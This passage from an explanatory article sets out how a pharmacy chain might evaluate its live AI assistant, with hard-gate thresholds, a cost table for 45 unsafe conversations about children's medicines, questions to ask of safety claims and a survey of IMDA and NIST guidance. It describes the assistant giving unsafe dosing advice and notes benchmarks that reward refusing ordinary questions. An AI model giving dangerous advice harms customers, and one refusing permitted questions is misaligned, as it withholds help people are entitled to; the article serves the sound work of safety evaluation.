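A team is much more likely to act on a result if it has agreed on the response before seeing it. Under the pharmacy's rule, a serious dosing failure blocks the release of a new version. If the live assistant failed on only one kind of question, the team would send those questions to a pharmacist. The team would withdraw the assistant if the possible harm still exceeded the savings after such limits.

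IMDA calls thresholds that allow no failures "hard-gates" and recommends them for severe or irreversible harm. Its example of a practical threshold comes from Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which by default requires 95% of answers to be safe. A single piece of harmful specialised advice requires investigation whatever the overall score.

The team may still revise a threshold after the test. IMDA accepts a looser one if, for example, another safeguard now catches the failures, but it wants the team to document its reasons so that nobody quietly loosens a threshold just to pass.

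#### A decision with costs

The two-stage review found 45 unsafe conversations among 10,000. A sample of 500 unflagged conversations contained no unsafe ones, but the review could still have missed up to about 58. That scales to between 450 and about 1,030 unsafe conversations a month, ignoring the sampling error in the 45. All the confirmed failures concerned children's medicines, the subject of 2,000 conversations a month. A pharmacist can answer these for $5 each.

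| Option | Savings per month | Extra staff cost | Possible harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on unchanged | $60,000 | $0 | $90,000 to $206,000 | −$146,000 to −$30,000 |
| Send questions about children's medicines to a pharmacist | $58,800 | $10,000 | $0 to $116,000 | −$67,000 to +$49,000 |
| Do the same, and read 2,500 more unflagged conversations without finding a failure | $58,800 | $15,000 | $0 to $20,000 | +$24,000 to +$44,000 |
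| Withdraw the assistant | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Carrying on loses money even on the most favourable interpretation of the results. Limiting the service removes the failures the team knows about, but losses from failures the team may have missed could still exceed the savings. The extra reading costs $5,000 and could settle the question.

The team can also decide in advance how to act on what that reading finds. If people have found one or two failures in the 3,000 unflagged conversations read by then, keeping the limited service would still be better than withdrawing it, even in the worst case. If they have found three, it might not be, and the team would withdraw the service.

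The limit itself needs testing. If the program that redirects questions misses one in ten, for example because a parent writes "my little one", about 45 unsafe conversations a month will still get through, at a cost of $9,000.

The calculation is also ethically weak because the chain receives the savings while its customers bear the injuries. A company that counted only the compensation it expected to pay would underestimate the harm. A hard gate avoids putting a price on a child's overdose. Here it leads to the same first step as the calculation, because after a confirmed serious failure the chain would immediately stop the assistant from answering questions about children's medicines.

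### Six questions to ask about a safety claim

Most people who rely on an AI product will never see its test records. They can still ask which system the testers used, which cases they chose and how many, who judged the answers, how often the judging was wrong, and what the company decided as a result. The table applies these questions to three claims a company might make:

| Question | "We tried it and found nothing" | "It scored 99% on a safety benchmark" | "We found 45 failures in 10,000 sampled conversations, and missed failures are bounded below 0.6%" |
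|---|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Unknown | Possibly the model without the product around it | The live product |
| Which cases? | Probably whatever came to mind | A fixed set of prompts, often public | Real conversations, if the sample was random |
| How many? | Unknown | Available if the company names the benchmark | 10,000, though people may have read far fewer |
| Who judged? | Probably the testers, by eye | Usually a rule or an LLM judge | Not stated |
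| What errors? | Unknown | Seldom stated | A limit on missed failures |
| What did the company decide? | Presumably to release | Not stated | Not stated |

"We tried it and found nothing" is weak evidence that a product is safe. It suggests that the product doesn't fail on most of the questions its makers thought of. If they asked 20 questions, they would almost certainly have seen a failure if the product failed half the time on questions like those. The claim sets no upper limit on how often the product fails for customers.

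A score of 99% on a safety benchmark only describes how a product did on those prompts, under that benchmark's definition of failure. It isn't reassuring for a pharmacy, because an assistant that gave 500 customers a month dangerous advice would score 99.5% on a perfectly representative test. IMDA also warns that the failing 1% could all be critical. A buyer should ask to read the failed answers and check whether the benchmark rewards a product for refusing ordinary questions.

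**"We found 45 failures in 10,000 sampled conversations"** sounds the worst of these claims but is the most informative. If the sample was random and people confirmed the failures, the reader can conclude that roughly 0.5 to 1% of conversations go wrong. The 0.6% limit covers only failures that the judge missed, so the reader has to add the 45 that it caught (0.45%) to get a limit on the overall failure rate.

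This claim gives the chain a rough estimate of how unsafe the assistant is, which it needs to decide on a response. The reader should still ask how serious the 45 failures were and what the company did about them. A buyer who prefers the company that reports no failures may choose the least tested product.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to report

Official guidance covers most of these questions, although much of it deals with benchmarks rather than live products.

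NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide to automated benchmark tests that the US standards agency published in January 2026. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to keep their claims within what the benchmark covers. The second request would rule out presenting a 99% benchmark score as proof that a pharmacy assistant is safe.

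In a companion report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each test item and separate the sources of variation in the scores. NIST tried this approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Another draft, from August, is closer to the pharmacy's needs. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own objectives, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains. NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November and addresses how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

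In July, institutes from nine countries and the European Union published joint guidance, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). They ask evaluators to state the purpose of the test in their report, define exactly what they measured and acknowledge what they left out. They also ask evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and to record every change they make to the procedure.

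However, the International Network leaves out red teaming, the interpretation of results, and tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. The pharmacy's main question, how often the assistant gives unsafe advice, calls for the last of these. According to the same document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning that the results hold under real-world conditions.

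Singapore's starter kit is the most useful of these documents for a product team. IMDA asks testers to break results down by topic, read the failed cases, and report how much scores vary between runs. It also recommends confidence intervals across runs, although these intervals provide no information about questions the test set leaves out.

Like the starter kit, the NIST drafts are voluntary, so a company can ignore all of this advice and still advertise its product as tested. A customer who wants the error rates or the failed cases will usually have to ask for them, preferably before signing a contract.
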